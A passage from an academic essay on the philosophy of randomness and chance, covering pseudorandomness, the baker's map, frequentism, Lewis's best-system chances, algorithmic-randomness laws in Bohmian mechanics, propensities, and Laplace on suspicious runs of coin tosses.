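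The restriction to efficient procedures is essential. Someone with unlimited computing power could run the generator on every possible seed and check whether the string in question ever appeared. This test would catch every generated string and almost never accuse a coin. But at a billion billion seeds per second it would take about 10^59 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. *Lecture 4*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, makes the general point that no deterministic method can stretch a short seed into long random strings in the eyes of an observer with unlimited computing power, whereas doing so for a limited observer is possible. (Strictly, it is possible if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Cryptographers use several functions that seem to be one-way, but nobody has proved that any are.)

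Goldreich's definition applies to a distribution of strings and not to a single string, because for any particular string there is a fast test that looks for that string. Choosing the seed by chance is therefore part of what makes the output pseudorandom, and anyone who learns the seed can calculate every digit. Eagle writes in his chapter on probability and randomness that pseudorandom sequences are neither produced by chance nor genuinely patternless. They do have a pattern, but the claim that they are not produced by chance is true only if the seed was not left to chance. His encyclopedia entry allows for a chance seed, giving the example of a program that starts at a chance moment and takes its seed from the computer's clock.

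A defender of the refined thesis could count each run of the generator as one trial with 2^256 possible results. If we repeat this trial with fresh seeds and write down only the seeds, we get an ordinary record of coin tosses, which is almost certain to be random. This shows again that whether events look orderly depends on how we record them. But the printed digits are outcomes too, and before anyone tossed the coin, the 500,000th digit had about a 1/2 chance of being a 1. Unlike the run of 700 heads, this counterexample does not depend on luck, because however many times we repeat the process, each million digits will contain only 256 bits of information, so the sequence of digits will never be random.

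### The baker's map, digit by digit

For randomness without chance, the best-known example is the baker's map, which stretches a square, cuts it in half and stacks the halves. Let p be a point's distance from the left edge and q its height, both between 0 and 1. One round moves the point as follows:

(p, q) → (2p, q/2) if p is less than 1/2,

(p, q) → (2p − 1, (q + 1)/2) otherwise.

This is easier to follow in binary. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal notation, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that has crossed the point. So p loses its first digit, which becomes the first digit of q:

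(0.p₁p₂p₃..., 0.q₁q₂q₃...) → (0.p₂p₃p₄..., 0.p₁q₁q₂...).

The first digit of p is 0 if the point is in the left half of the square and 1 if it is in the right half. A record of which half the point is in therefore copies out the digits of its starting value of p, one per round. For instance, if p starts at 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, and q starts at 0.25, which is 0.01, the first few rounds go like this:

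| Rounds completed | p | q | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1011 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.0101 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10101 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.110101 | 0 |

After this, p stays at 0, so the rest of the record is all zeros. Almost every number between 0 and 1 has a Martin-Löf random sequence of binary digits, though this starting point does not. If p starts at a number that does, the record is Martin-Löf random.

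The starting points whose records begin with a given n digits fill a vertical strip of width 1/2^n, so areas in the square correspond exactly to the fair-coin measure. Someone who knows p to ten binary digits can predict ten entries but has no information about the eleventh. Yet the point's exact position at any moment fixes its whole future. It also fixes its past, because each digit that p loses becomes the first digit of q.

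Like the generator, the map turns a starting value into a long record by a fixed rule. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a generator's seed is finite, whereas the map starts from a real number, which can have infinitely many digits and no pattern.

### Is the chance in the starting point?

An obvious reply is that the chance in this case comes at the beginning. If a chance process picked the starting point, with equal areas equally probable, the digits of p would be like independent tosses of a fair coin, and the map would only reveal them one at a time.

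The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to the suggestion that chance picked a world's initial state. First, the initial state may be a brute fact, with no earlier process to produce it. Second, even if chance did pick it, only the first outcome would have happened by chance, since the rest would follow from it by the laws.

The second answer fits poorly with what Eagle says about generators. He counts a generator's whole output as having come about by chance because the seed did, although the digits follow from the seed just as strictly. If chance in a seed is enough for chance in everything that follows, it should be enough here too. The first answer is better because a counterexample needs only one possible world in which the starting point is a brute fact and its digits happen to be random.

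Some philosophers deny that initial conditions are brute facts. On Loewer's view, the laws include a probability distribution over initial conditions. This builds on the work of the philosopher of physics David Albert, who wanted to explain why entropy increases towards the future and not the past, and proposed as a law that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* objects that such a law makes a highly orderly beginning very probable, so it is an odd way to explain random sequences. It also argues that a law spreading the chances evenly over all possible beginnings would have nothing to explain, because almost all of them lead to random sequences anyway.

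This last argument is open to an objection. "Almost all" here means all except a set with zero area, and a defender of initial chances can ask why we should base our expectations on area unless it measures how probable the beginnings were. But to save the refined thesis, the defender has to show that every possible deterministic world has such chances, and nobody has done that.

Real physical systems are less clear counterexamples than the imaginary baker's square. Energy stays constant in a closed system, and many closed systems have regions of possible states that they never leave, which prevents them from behaving like a coin. Eagle therefore looks to open systems such as Edward Lorenz's model of convection in the atmosphere, which is *mixing*, meaning that the state at one time becomes less relevant to the state n steps later as n grows, and irrelevant in the limit. If we look at such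 a system only at long intervals, the record will be very like a record of coin tosses, but some dependence between successive entries may remain, because mixing only guarantees that dependence fades. Any remaining dependence would make some pairs of digits slightly too common, and in the long run the record would not even be normal.

### Laws that nobody could compute

With the baker's map, the law is simple and the disorder is in the starting point. The disorder can also be in the law, with a simple starting point, as the philosopher Paul Humphreys showed in 1978 in *Is "Physical Randomness" Just Indeterminism in Disguise?*. He used the logician Richard Montague's definition of a deterministic theory, on which histories that agree at one moment agree at every moment. He proved Montague's conjecture that a system can obey such a theory and still produce a sequence that is random by von Mises's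 standard, with Church's restriction to computable place selections.

Humphreys's system is in state 0 or 1 at each moment, and its law uses Ville's construction to specify which. Here the construction covers every computable selection. No algorithm can list all of these selections, so no algorithm can compute the sequence, but a formula of arithmetic defines it exactly. Humphreys stresses that the output is random even for someone with complete information about the system's state, so its randomness does not depend on ignorance.

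Humphreys notes in the last line of the proof that the share of ones approaches 1/2 from above. Like Ville's sequences, this one is therefore not Martin-Löf random. Eagle concedes that the result falls slightly short for this reason, but thinks a more complicated law could probably avoid the problem.

An outcome can be random even when the process that produces it is not, as with Chaitin's number Ω. Calude uses Ω to argue that randomness does not require indeterminism, because its digits are completely fixed and yet Martin-Löf random. A theory's only law could be that the state at step n is the nth digit of Ω. Any two systems that obeyed this law would have exactly the same history, so the theory would be deterministic by Montague's definition, but that history would be random by the usual standard.

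One might object that this is just an infinite list, not a law of nature. Bertrand Russell had noticed that if any mathematical function of time counts as a law, then every possible history is deterministic. Humphreys agrees that we have to draw a line somewhere, but sees no reason to assume that a deterministic universe would be simple. Someone who insists on computable laws can use the baker's map instead, whose law is computable although most of its starting points are not. For the record to be random, the law, the starting point, or both must be uncomputable. Otherwise a program could calculate the record from them, which would make it a computable sequence and therefore not random.

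Indeterministic systems can also lack chances. A long series of trials with Norton's dome, for example, could give a random sequence, but the refined thesis concerns what the trials *would* give, and there seems to be no fact about that.

### Short sequences and unrepeatable events

A very short sequence cannot be compressed, because any program that prints it will be at least as long as the sequence. Strictly speaking, all very short sequences therefore count as random. This is not a problem in a long series of trials, but Eagle argues that some events are unrepeatable, so the sequences containing them must be short. His examples are the Big Bang, your birth, and the death of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The timing of Kelly's death may have been a matter of chance, but he was bound to die at some point.

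This leads to a dilemma. If short sequences are random, then Kelly's death belongs to a random sequence although it did not happen by chance. If they are not random, then an unrepeatable chance event belongs to no random sequence. We can't choose between these options by looking at outcomes alone, because a single 1 looks the same whether or not chance produced it.

This objection is less convincing than the others. Eagle makes events unrepeatable by specifying *your* birth rather than the birth of someone exactly like you. But a chance depends on the kind of process, and philosophers generally expect exact duplicates of a trial to have the same chances. If so, duplicates ought to count as repetitions. Any number of men just like Kelly would all die eventually, giving a sequence of only ones, and the refined thesis would correctly imply that his death was not a matter of chance. The Big Bang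 may be a harder case, but it is also less clearly the outcome of a trial.

### What counts as the same trial

Allowing duplicates leaves open which trials count as duplicates. John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that any event belongs to an indefinite number of classes. When Lizzie tosses a coin on Tuesday, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the event is a coin toss, a toss on a Tuesday and a toss by Lizzie. Each description places it in a different sequence of results, and some of these sequences may be random while others are not. If her coin lands heads, the event also belongs to the class of tosses that land heads, in which every result is the same. Frequentists, who identify the chance of an outcome with its frequency in some class of trials, therefore have to say which class they mean, and so does anyone who accepts the refined thesis. This is known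 as the *reference class problem*.

Few people would accept the class of tosses that land heads, because we can't tell whether a toss belongs to it until we know the result. The choice is harder with the coin-flipping machine that Diaconis used. If "the same conditions" means exactly the same launch, the coin will land the same way every time, and the refined thesis will imply that it did not land that way by chance. If the phrase means the same person flipping the same coin vigorously, the results will be jumbled, or nearly so, and the thesis will imply the opposite. So we can't use the thesis to determine whether coin tossing involves chance until we decide how finely to describe a toss.

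Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but there may be several equally narrow ones. We might have good statistics for Lizzie's tosses and for Tuesday tosses, but none for Lizzie's Tuesday tosses. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, suggested using a class that no relevant property can divide into parts with different frequencies. Eagle points out that this amounts to requiring the class to form a random sequence, so using it to choose which sequence ought to be random is circular. Von Mises rejected the question, holding that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

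Alan Hájek argues that every adequate account of probability faces some version of the problem, which suggests that chances are always relative to a way of describing the trial. The refined thesis could then be relative too: under a given description, a toss happens by chance if and only if repetitions under that description would give a random sequence. But this makes the Principal Principle harder to apply, because Lizzie can have only one credence that her coin will land heads, and she needs to know which of the many chances should guide it.

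According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, the problem is less severe for someone using statistics or machine learning to make predictions about many individuals at once. Purely statistical methods can then minimize it, although they can't solve it for any one individual. This doesn't help the refined thesis, which is about individual outcomes.

### With probability one

A weaker statement has none of these exceptions. An infinite series of fair, independent trials with two possible results will, with probability one, produce a Martin-Löf random sequence. This theorem holds because the set of sequences that fail Martin-Löf's tests has probability zero under the fair-coin measure. Likewise, if the trials are biased or dependent, the sequence will, with probability one, be random relative to the measure that describes them.

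Similarly, for finite records, the counting bound makes clearly compressible runs very improbable. The all-heads run and the run with more than 700 heads are consistent with these results, which make such runs improbable but not impossible. The generator's output is also consistent with them, because its digits are not independent.

The theorem also avoids Jeffrey's objection. It gives the probability of a random sequence if someone tosses the coin, and implies nothing about what a coin that nobody tosses would have done. But it doesn't settle whether a random sequence must have come from chance, and the baker's map and Ω are reasons to think that it need not. It also can't explain what chance is, because it assumes trials that already have chances, and those chances determine which sequences are improbable.

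## Deriving chance from patterns in outcomes

The theorem about random sequences starts from trials that already have chances. Some philosophers instead start with a record of everything that happens, which contains outcomes but no chances, and look for a pattern in it that could make it true that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. If they succeed, process randomness is a feature of outcomes after all, though perhaps of many outcomes taken together.

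Deriving chance from patterns in outcomes is attractive because the patterns, at least, are familiar. We can watch a coin land, but nobody has ever seen its chance of landing heads. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, observes that many of the most important scientific theories explain events by stating their chances, although it is far from clear what chances are or what makes such statements true.

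### Frequencies

The simplest proposal identifies the chance of heads with the share of actual tosses that land heads. Hájek (2010), in *Mises redux-redux*, calls this *finite frequentism* and gives fifteen arguments against it. On this view, a coin tossed only once has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, and no coin tossed exactly seven times can be fair, since half of seven is not a whole number. If Kerrich had destroyed his coin after its 10,000 tosses, its chance of heads would have been exactly 0.5067, and another coin from the same mint would probably have had a different chance, however alike the two were. Finite frequentism also implies that a full record of the tosses could never mislead us about the chance, though we normally treat a frequency as evidence about a chance, and evidence can mislead.

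Von Mises avoided these results by moving to infinite sequences. He defined probability only for *collectives*, his name for sequences irregular enough to meet his condition on place selections. The probability of a 1 is the limiting share of ones in the collective. He needed the condition because a limiting share of 1/2 is not enough to make the probability of each trial 1/2. If a coin alternated between tails and heads forever, half its tosses would land heads, but nobody would say that the hundredth had a 1/2 chance of doing so. In a collective, every rule for choosing trials in advance gives the same limiting share, so 1/2 is as good a guide to one selection of trials as to any other.

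Ville's theorem shows that von Mises's condition is too weak, and Martin-Löf's stronger condition presupposes a measure, which looks circular in a definition of chance. But a frequentist can avoid the circularity by using the tests of whether a sequence looks like tosses of *some* coin, without specifying its bias, since the outcomes then determine the bias. Schnorr wrote in 1971 that once we have clarified the concept of a random sequence, we can define the probability of an event as its limiting frequency in such a sequence.

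In *Mises redux*, first published in 1977, Jeffrey (1992) quotes Schnorr's remark and disagrees. He accepts that Martin-Löf overcame the technical obstacle to von Mises's programme, but thinks that this obstacle had distracted people from a worse one. Real sequences of tosses are finite, because coins wear out and people stop tossing them. Jeffrey calls it a "metaphysical conceit" to identify a process with the infinite sequence it would produce if it ran for ever, and argues that doing so gives probability no physical meaning. The actual tosses can't determine a limiting frequency, since any first million results are compatible with any limit, and there may be no fact about how the other tosses would have landed.

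Hájek's case against frequentism is therefore a dilemma, which the philosopher Jer Steeger summarises in defending frequentism. Probabilities are either the finite frequencies that we can study or frequencies in imaginary infinite sequences, and Hájek rejects both options. Steeger responds by treating the hypothetical frequencies as approximations. The limit can be an inexact description of the long finite runs that do occur, much as a smooth curve describes a coastline, rather than a description of an imaginary run of tosses. This is a reasonable account of what many statisticians do with limits, but it assigns no chance to a coin that someone tosses only once, because there is no long run to describe.

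Von Mises accepted that his theory gave no probabilities for single cases, but it is harder to accept that a limit depends on the order of the outcomes. Suppose the share of heads in an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has a limit of 1/2. If we list the first two heads, then the first tail, then the next two heads, then the next tail, and so on, every toss still appears exactly once, but the limiting share of heads is now 2/3. Von Mises could object that HHTHHT... is predictable, so it is not a collective. But we could instead toss a second coin, with a 2/3 chance of heads, to decide whether to list the next head or the next tail. With probability one, the new list is a collective in which the limiting share of heads is 2/3.

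The natural reply is to order the tosses by when they happen. Hájek imagines tossing a coin on a train that shunts back and forth along a track, so that the tosses' order from west to east differs from their order in time. The frequentist has to explain why the chance of heads should depend on one order rather than the other, when neither seems relevant to how the coin lands.

Some sequences have no limiting frequency. If a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) extends frequentism to such cases by connecting it with theories that allow an event to have a range of probabilities. This makes frequentism more complete, but it doesn't solve its problems with single tosses or the order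 of outcomes.

### Chance in the best summary

Lewis agreed with the frequentists that the whole pattern of events fixes the chances, but he made the connection less direct. He held that the laws of nature belong to whichever summary of everything that ever happens best balances simplicity with the amount of information it gives. If that summary includes probabilities, those are the chances.

Suppose a world's entire history consists of 10,000 coin tosses. If the results alternate, the four words "heads and tails alternate" describe the whole record. If they follow the binary digits of π, a formula can describe it nearly as briefly. But if the record is incompressible, any summary that gives every result is about as long as the record itself. "Each toss is independent, with a 1/2 chance of heads" is far shorter, and it gives the frequencies and patterns to expect, though not the result of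 any particular toss. In this way, a lack of pattern in outcomes can put chance into a world. Similarly, a short statement of the probabilities provides most of what a summary of the record of double sixes needs, and a complete list adds only about 1,830 bits of detail.

Informativeness includes what Lewis called *fit*, the probability that a summary gives to the actual history. Kerrich's 10,000 results are about two and a half times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.5067 as if it is 0.5. That is a small gain in fit, and 0.5067 is a less simple number, so the best summary might well keep 0.5. Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, mentions this rounding as one of two ways Lewis departs from frequentism. The other is that an alternating history gets a deterministic law, whatever its frequencies.

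Lewis's theory also handles single cases better. If only two atoms of some heavy element ever exist, we can learn almost nothing from the frequency of decay among them, but a general law about atomic nuclei may still give them a half-life. A coin tossed once can have a 1/2 chance of heads because the best summary covers coins in general.

When history is infinite, fit can fail to distinguish between summaries. The fair-coin measure and a measure on which the chance of heads is 0.6 both give every infinite sequence probability zero, so both have zero fit with every history, including those that plainly favour one of them. Martin-Löf randomness is a possible replacement for fit. Belot argues that a history must be random relative to its chances, since otherwise someone who saw enough of it could reject those chances at any level of significance. No sequence is random relative to both 0.5 and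 0.6, so this requirement distinguishes the two measures. It doesn't single out one measure, though. A sequence that is random relative to the fair-coin measure is also random relative to a measure that gives the sequence's first million results probability one and treats the rest as fair tosses, so simplicity has to exclude such rivals.

### Undermining

If the pattern of events fixes the chances, events that would have made the chances different can still have a positive chance of happening. In the world of 10,000 tosses with a jumbled record, the chance of heads is 1/2, so the chance of 10,000 heads in a row is 1/2^10,000. By the Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of heads should have a credence of 1/2^10,000 in that outcome. But if the coin had landed heads every time, the best summary would have been "always heads", and the chance of heads would not have been 1/2. So 10,000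 heads is impossible given that the chance of heads is 1/2, and the credence should be zero.

Lewis called this the "big bad bug". The difference between 1/2^10,000 and zero hardly matters in practice, but the contradiction remains. Ismael (2008) writes in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* that it threatens a very broad class of accounts of chance, and philosophers have not settled on a response.

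The best-known response amends the principle. Let T be the proposition that a certain theory gives the true chances. In place of C(p | T) = Ch(p), where Ch(p) is the chance that the theory gives to p, the new version requires

C(p | T) = Ch(p | T).

If T says that the chance of heads is 1/2, both sides are now zero for 10,000 heads, because T rules that record out.

The amendment removes the contradiction but may leave the principle too weak. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, considers finite worlds in which the chance of heads is simply the share of tosses that land heads. Suppose someone there begins with equal credence in every possible record. After 500 heads in a row, this person still has a credence of only 1/2 in heads on the next toss, and will never learn from experience. Yet they satisfy the new principle. Given that 90 per cent of all tosses land heads, they consider every arrangement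 of that many heads equally probable, and those arrangements are also equally probable, given the same information, when the chance of heads is 0.9. The new principle therefore can't be the whole truth about how chance should guide belief.

### Belot's argument from computability

Belot also argues that Lewis's best-system account of chance fits badly with his Principal Principle. He uses simple worlds whose histories are infinite binary sequences and makes two assumptions about the best system. The first is that a history must be random, in the sense above, relative to its chances. The second is that every history a program can print must have some chances, which is plausible because a short program is an excellent summary of the history it prints.

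1. Take any computable sequence, such as 010101..., and let λ be its chances. The sequence is random relative to λ, and a computable sequence can be random relative to a computable measure only if the measure gives it positive probability.
2. The Principal Principle tells a person what to believe on the supposition that the chances are λ. For such a conditional credence to make sense here, the person must start with some positive credence that λ gives the chances.
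3. The person therefore starts with some positive credence, c, in the sequence itself.
4. As the person sees more of the sequence, their initial credence in what they have seen so far falls towards c. Their credence in the correct next digit is the ratio of two successive values of this quantity, so it tends to c/c, which is 1.
5. The same reasoning applies to every computable sequence, so the person must eventually learn to predict all of them.

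Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no algorithm can learn to predict every computable binary sequence. Given any prediction algorithm, we can construct a sequence by making each digit the opposite of the one the algorithm predicts. The sequence is computable because the algorithm is, but every prediction is wrong. So nobody with computable initial credences can satisfy the Principal Principle for chances of this kind.

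Frequentism does no better. If the chance of heads can be any number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many hypotheses about it, and no one can give them all positive credence, so no initial credences satisfy the principle. If we allow only computable frequencies, some initial credences do satisfy it, but Belot proves that none of those credences are computable.

He compares a theory that requires uncomputable credences to one that requires rational people to solve the halting problem. Predicting every computable sequence is slightly easier than that, though still beyond any program. Someone could answer that ideal rationality already exceeds what any program can do, since it requires certainty about every logical truth. That answer suits philosophers who treat rationality as an unreachable ideal, but it suits Lewis less well. His best system is best by *our* standards, and it would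 be odd if a summary designed for creatures like us were one that none of us could use properly.

Belot considers several repairs. One is to require only that a person's predictions about the next outcome approach the chances as evidence accumulates. A rule that goes back to Bayes and Laplace does this for coins of any bias. After k heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after seven heads in ten. Frequentists can therefore avoid the problem this way, but Putnam's argument still applies to histories with deterministic laws. Another repair is to say that the only computable histories with chances are those in a collection that some program can learn to predict. But it is hard to say where to stop, because we can always add a few more computable histories to such a collection and a program could still learn it.

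### Laws that allow only random histories

Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, make outcome randomness part of the laws. They compare two laws for a coin tossed infinitely many times. Under L, the tosses are independent, with equal probabilities of heads and tails. Under L*, the whole sequence is Martin-Löf random, which guarantees that the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2.

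| | L | L* |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible histories** | Every infinite sequence | Only Martin-Löf random sequences |
| **Heads for ever** | Possible, with probability zero | Impossible |
| **Heads on the first 1,000 tosses** | Possible | Possible |
| **Compared with the same kind of law for a 0.9 bias** | Allows the same histories | Has no history in common with it |

They object that L excludes no history. A law with a 0.9 chance of heads allows exactly the same histories, so even the complete record of a world may not be enough to determine which law governs it. If L were true and the coin happened to land heads forever, no inquirer could discover L. By contrast, deterministic laws such as two versions of Newton's theory with different gravitational constants allow different histories, and so do L* and its 0.9 counterpart. The approach also extends to trials that are not independent. A Markov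 chain can have its own starred law, which requires the history to be random relative to the chain's measure.

Barrett and Chen offer two readings of L*. On the *generative* reading, a special kind of chance produces the tosses one after another. It behaves like ordinary chance except that it can never produce a nonrandom infinite sequence. This is hard to picture, because any finite run of heads is allowed, so there is no toss at which the coin would have to land tails to keep the history random. On the *constraining* reading, which they prefer, L* specifies which complete histories are possible, without producing them or implying that earlier events bring about later ones. Einstein's field equations specify which whole spacetimes are possible in the same way.

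The constraining reading doesn't use chances, so it is more a replacement for chance than an analysis of it. Someone could accept L* and still be certain that the next ten tosses will land heads, since ten results make no difference to whether an infinite sequence is random. Getting from L* to a credence of 1/2 in heads on the next toss requires the further assumption that the order of the outcomes does not matter.

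Followers of Lewis can also use L*, treating it as part of the best summary rather than as something that governs events. This deals with zero fit, because at most one of the starred laws for different biases is true of a given history, so we no longer have to compare probabilities. Barrett and Chen think it also deals with undermining, because L* rules out the histories that would undermine L.

This second benefit is doubtful. In an infinite sequence of tosses, L already gives the undermining histories a total probability of zero, so no positive chance conflicts with the zero credence. The contradiction arises in finite worlds, where a condition on infinite sequences excludes nothing. One could instead forbid finite histories that a program can shorten by more than, say, 20 bits, but the last few tosses would then sometimes have to compensate for the earlier ones, so the tosses would no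 longer be independent in any ordinary sense.

### Random positions in Bohmian mechanics

The most detailed application of these laws is to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics. Every particle always has a definite position, and a wave function guides its motion. Recovering the usual quantum predictions requires a *distribution postulate*, the assumption that the initial positions follow the Born measure, which gives probabilities by squaring the size of the wave function. But the particles had only one initial arrangement, and it is not obvious what it means for a single arrangement to follow a probability distribution.

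Albert suggested imagining that God placed the particles by some genuinely probabilistic procedure. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, object that this makes everything depend on a procedure that nobody understands. In their *algorithmic Bohmian mechanics*, they instead postulate that the arrangement itself is Martin-Löf random relative to the Born measure, which replaces a claim about process randomness with one about outcome randomness.

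They illustrate the idea with an endless row of particles, each with a definite spin in one direction. An experimenter measures each particle's spin at right angles to that direction by passing it between magnets. Each particle's wave function is spread evenly over a small ball. The magnets send a particle up if it starts in the top half of its ball and down if it starts in the bottom half. If the starting positions follow a Martin-Löf random sequence, with 1 for the top half and 0 for the bottom, the measurement results reproduce that sequence, much as the baker's map reproduces the digits of its starting point. The proportion of "up" results is then certain to converge to one half, whereas the usual theory gives this only probability one.

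This placement works for one direction of measurement. If the magnets are at another angle, the result depends on which side of a tilted line each particle is on, and the rule doesn't determine that. Barrett and colleagues therefore use further digits of the random sequence to fix each position more and more precisely. The first digit puts particle 1 in the top or bottom half. The next two move particle 1 to the left or right within its half and put particle 2 in the top or bottom half. The next three refine the first two positions and place particle 3. Continuing forever spreads the particles evenly over all angles, so measuring along any direction an experimenter can compute gives a random sequence of results.

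However, no placement can give random results for *every* series of measurements. Someone who knew exactly where each particle was could tilt the magnets each time to make it go up. Barrett and colleagues call such measurements "sneaky" and exclude them by considering only computable series of measurements, because no algorithm can produce a list of angles that makes every particle go up. Church had excluded unbeatable gambling systems in the same way.

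Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics*, prove the general result. They treat the positions of all N particles as a single point with 3N coordinates and assume that the wave function is computable. If the point is random relative to the Born measure, any computable series of measurements gives outcomes that are random relative to the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns to them. (The precise condition is slightly weaker than computability. A program must be able to calculate the outcomes from any random starting point, given a number that measures how random the point is.)

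The restriction can allow ordinary experiments in which physicists choose the angles by tossing a coin or consulting a random number generator, provided that the theory counts the coin or generator as part of the physical system. Its behaviour then follows from the same initial arrangement, and the whole experiment can still be computable in the required sense. The restriction excludes angles that come from outside the system and match the particles' positions without any physical process producing the match.

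### What the evidence can't decide

No finite amount of evidence could favour L* over L, although L* was meant to bring probabilistic laws closer to the evidence. Every finite record is compatible with both, because any finite string can begin a Martin-Löf random sequence. Even a complete infinite record would not favour L* if it were random, since L allows it too. Algorithmic Bohmian mechanics has the same limitation. Barrett and colleagues describe its predictions as statistical rather than probabilistic, and these predictions concern the limit, so the new postulate alone does not forbid "up" on each of the first million measurements.

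Different definitions of randomness give different laws. If L* required Schnorr randomness, it would allow some histories that the Martin-Löf version forbids. Barrett and Chen point out that no algorithm could use the outcomes to distinguish the two laws, and they suggest that we can learn such a law only up to a class of computationally indistinguishable alternatives. This concession weakens their objection to L, which was that under L inquirers may be unable to identify the true law even with complete evidence. Inquirers limited to algorithms have the same problem with L*, although the laws they cannot distinguish agree about all frequencies.

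A critic may also reasonably ask why the laws of nature should refer to what computers can detect. Barrett and Chen answer that algorithmic randomness is the best account we have of what it means to lack a pattern, and that they would revise the law if a better account appeared. But the Martin-Löf version allows a history that follows the digits of Chaitin's number Ω, even though Ω is definable. Someone who thinks that a probabilistic law should exclude every definable history will want a stricter law, and no experiment could decide between the two laws.

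The constraint also applies to all of history at once. Under L*, the even-numbered tosses of a coin can't repeat the odd-numbered tosses before them for ever, because a program could then compress the record by half. Under L this is possible, though it has probability zero. Jeffrey, Hájek and Eagle, among others, object that long-run theories of chance make separate tosses depend on one another, and they would presumably object here too. Barrett and Chen reply that neither of any two finite stretches of tosses constrains the other, so nobody could notice or exploit the dependence. This is correct, and a good defence against the charge that L* conflicts with observation. But it also means that L* rules nothing out if the universe contains only finitely many tosses. Jeffrey's objection to von Mises, that processes do not go on for ever, therefore applies fully to L*.

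### Propensities

A *propensity theorist* thinks that all these accounts are mistaken to start from outcomes rather than from the process that produces them. On this view, which Karl Popper introduced in the 1950s, a chance is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. Popper tied the tendency to long-run frequencies, but many later propensity theorists attach it to the single trial. They treat outcomes as evidence about the process, and this evidence can be misleading, since a fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row.

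Propensities also seem to explain outcomes better than Lewis's chances do. Samples of the same radioactive element decay at the same rate in different laboratories, and a propensity theorist can say that they do so because their atoms have the same tendency to decay. For Lewis, those decays partly determine the chance, so it is unclear how the chance could explain them. His followers reply that a summary explains an event by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. That is one kind of explanation, but it doesn't explain why the pattern exists. Lewis's view also implies that an atom's chance of decaying today depends partly on what other atoms will do centuries from now, which is hard to believe if the chance is a fact about the atom.

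"Tendency" may be just another word for chance. Barrett and Chen say that they understand what it is for an outcome to be possible or impossible, but not what it is for a set-up to have a propensity of 0.2 to bring one about. A propensity theorist can answer that mass and charge also come in degrees, and physicists do not define them in terms of things that don't come in degrees. Paul Humphreys raised a more specific difficulty. If a factory's machine has some probability of making a faulty bolt, there is also a probability that a given faulty bolt came from that machine, but the bolt has no tendency to have come from anywhere. So not every probability that the mathematics allows can be a propensity, although the chances of future events may still be.

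Lewis objected that if a propensity of 0.2 is a basic physical quantity, like charge, knowing about it gives us no reason to have a credence of 0.2 that the outcome will occur. But Lewis can derive a version of the Principal Principle from his own theory only by assuming constraints on inductive reasoning, and *Chance, credence, and the principle* (1998) argues that his philosophy can't justify those constraints either. If so, the Principal Principle is a problem for both propensity theories and Lewis's own. Belot's argument concerns only theories that reduce chance to patterns, but he likewise warns that he does not take other theories to be immune.

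The propensity theorist must also accept the histories that Barrett and Chen wanted to exclude. In a world where a fair coin lands heads forever, everyone who studies the coin will reach the wrong conclusion, and more evidence will only make them more confident. That seems tolerable, since a process that is able to produce 100 heads in a row is not obviously less able to produce another 100. But it means we can't tell from outcomes alone whether we live in such a world, and have to reason from how improbable it would be.

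## What a sequence shows about its source

We usually have to judge a process by its results. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, almost anyone will conclude that the coin or the tossing is unfair. The low probability of 100 heads can't be what counts against the coin, because a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce any other sequence of 100 tosses, including the jumbled ones that nobody finds suspicious.

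### Laplace and the two-headed coin

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated into English in 1902), rejected the idea that twenty heads in a row are harder for a coin to produce than a mixture of heads and tails. That could only be true if earlier tosses influenced later ones. He gave two explanations of our suspicion of such a run, though Gács, in a comment that appears in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), notes that Laplace did not strictly distinguish them.

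In an example from Laplace, we see letters on a table that spell "Constantinople" and conclude that somebody arranged them. The letters are as likely to fall in that order by chance as in any other, but a person is far more likely to choose a word than a meaningless string. Laplace added that if no language contained the word, we would not suspect a particular cause.

Suppose that before tossing a coin we have a credence of one in a million that it has two heads, and otherwise take it to be fair. A two-headed coin is certain to give n heads in a row, and a fair coin does so with probability 1/2^n, so each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads.

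| Heads in a row | Odds (two-headed to fair) |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 to 980 |
| 20 | about even |
| 30 | about 1,070 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10^24 to 1 |

A jumble has no such effect. Suppose we also have a credence of one in a million that somebody fixed the results in advance, but no idea which of the 2^100 possible strings they chose. Our credence that somebody fixed the results to give any particular jumble is then one in a million divided by 2^100. If that jumble turns up, it favours this hypothesis over a fair coin by a factor of 2^100, which only brings the odds back to one in a million. A run of 100 heads is different because people who cheat with coins are much more likely to aim for heads than for one particular jumble.

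The 100 heads are evidence against a fair coin, but not against chance in general. A coin with a 0.99 chance of heads would land heads in all of 100 tosses about 37 per cent of the time. Someone who has examined both sides of the coin might therefore conclude that the process involves chance but is heavily biased.

Laplace's reasoning requires a rival hypothesis and a prior credence in it. People often disagree about prior credences, and a record can look suspicious before anyone has thought of a cause for it.

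### Tests chosen in advance

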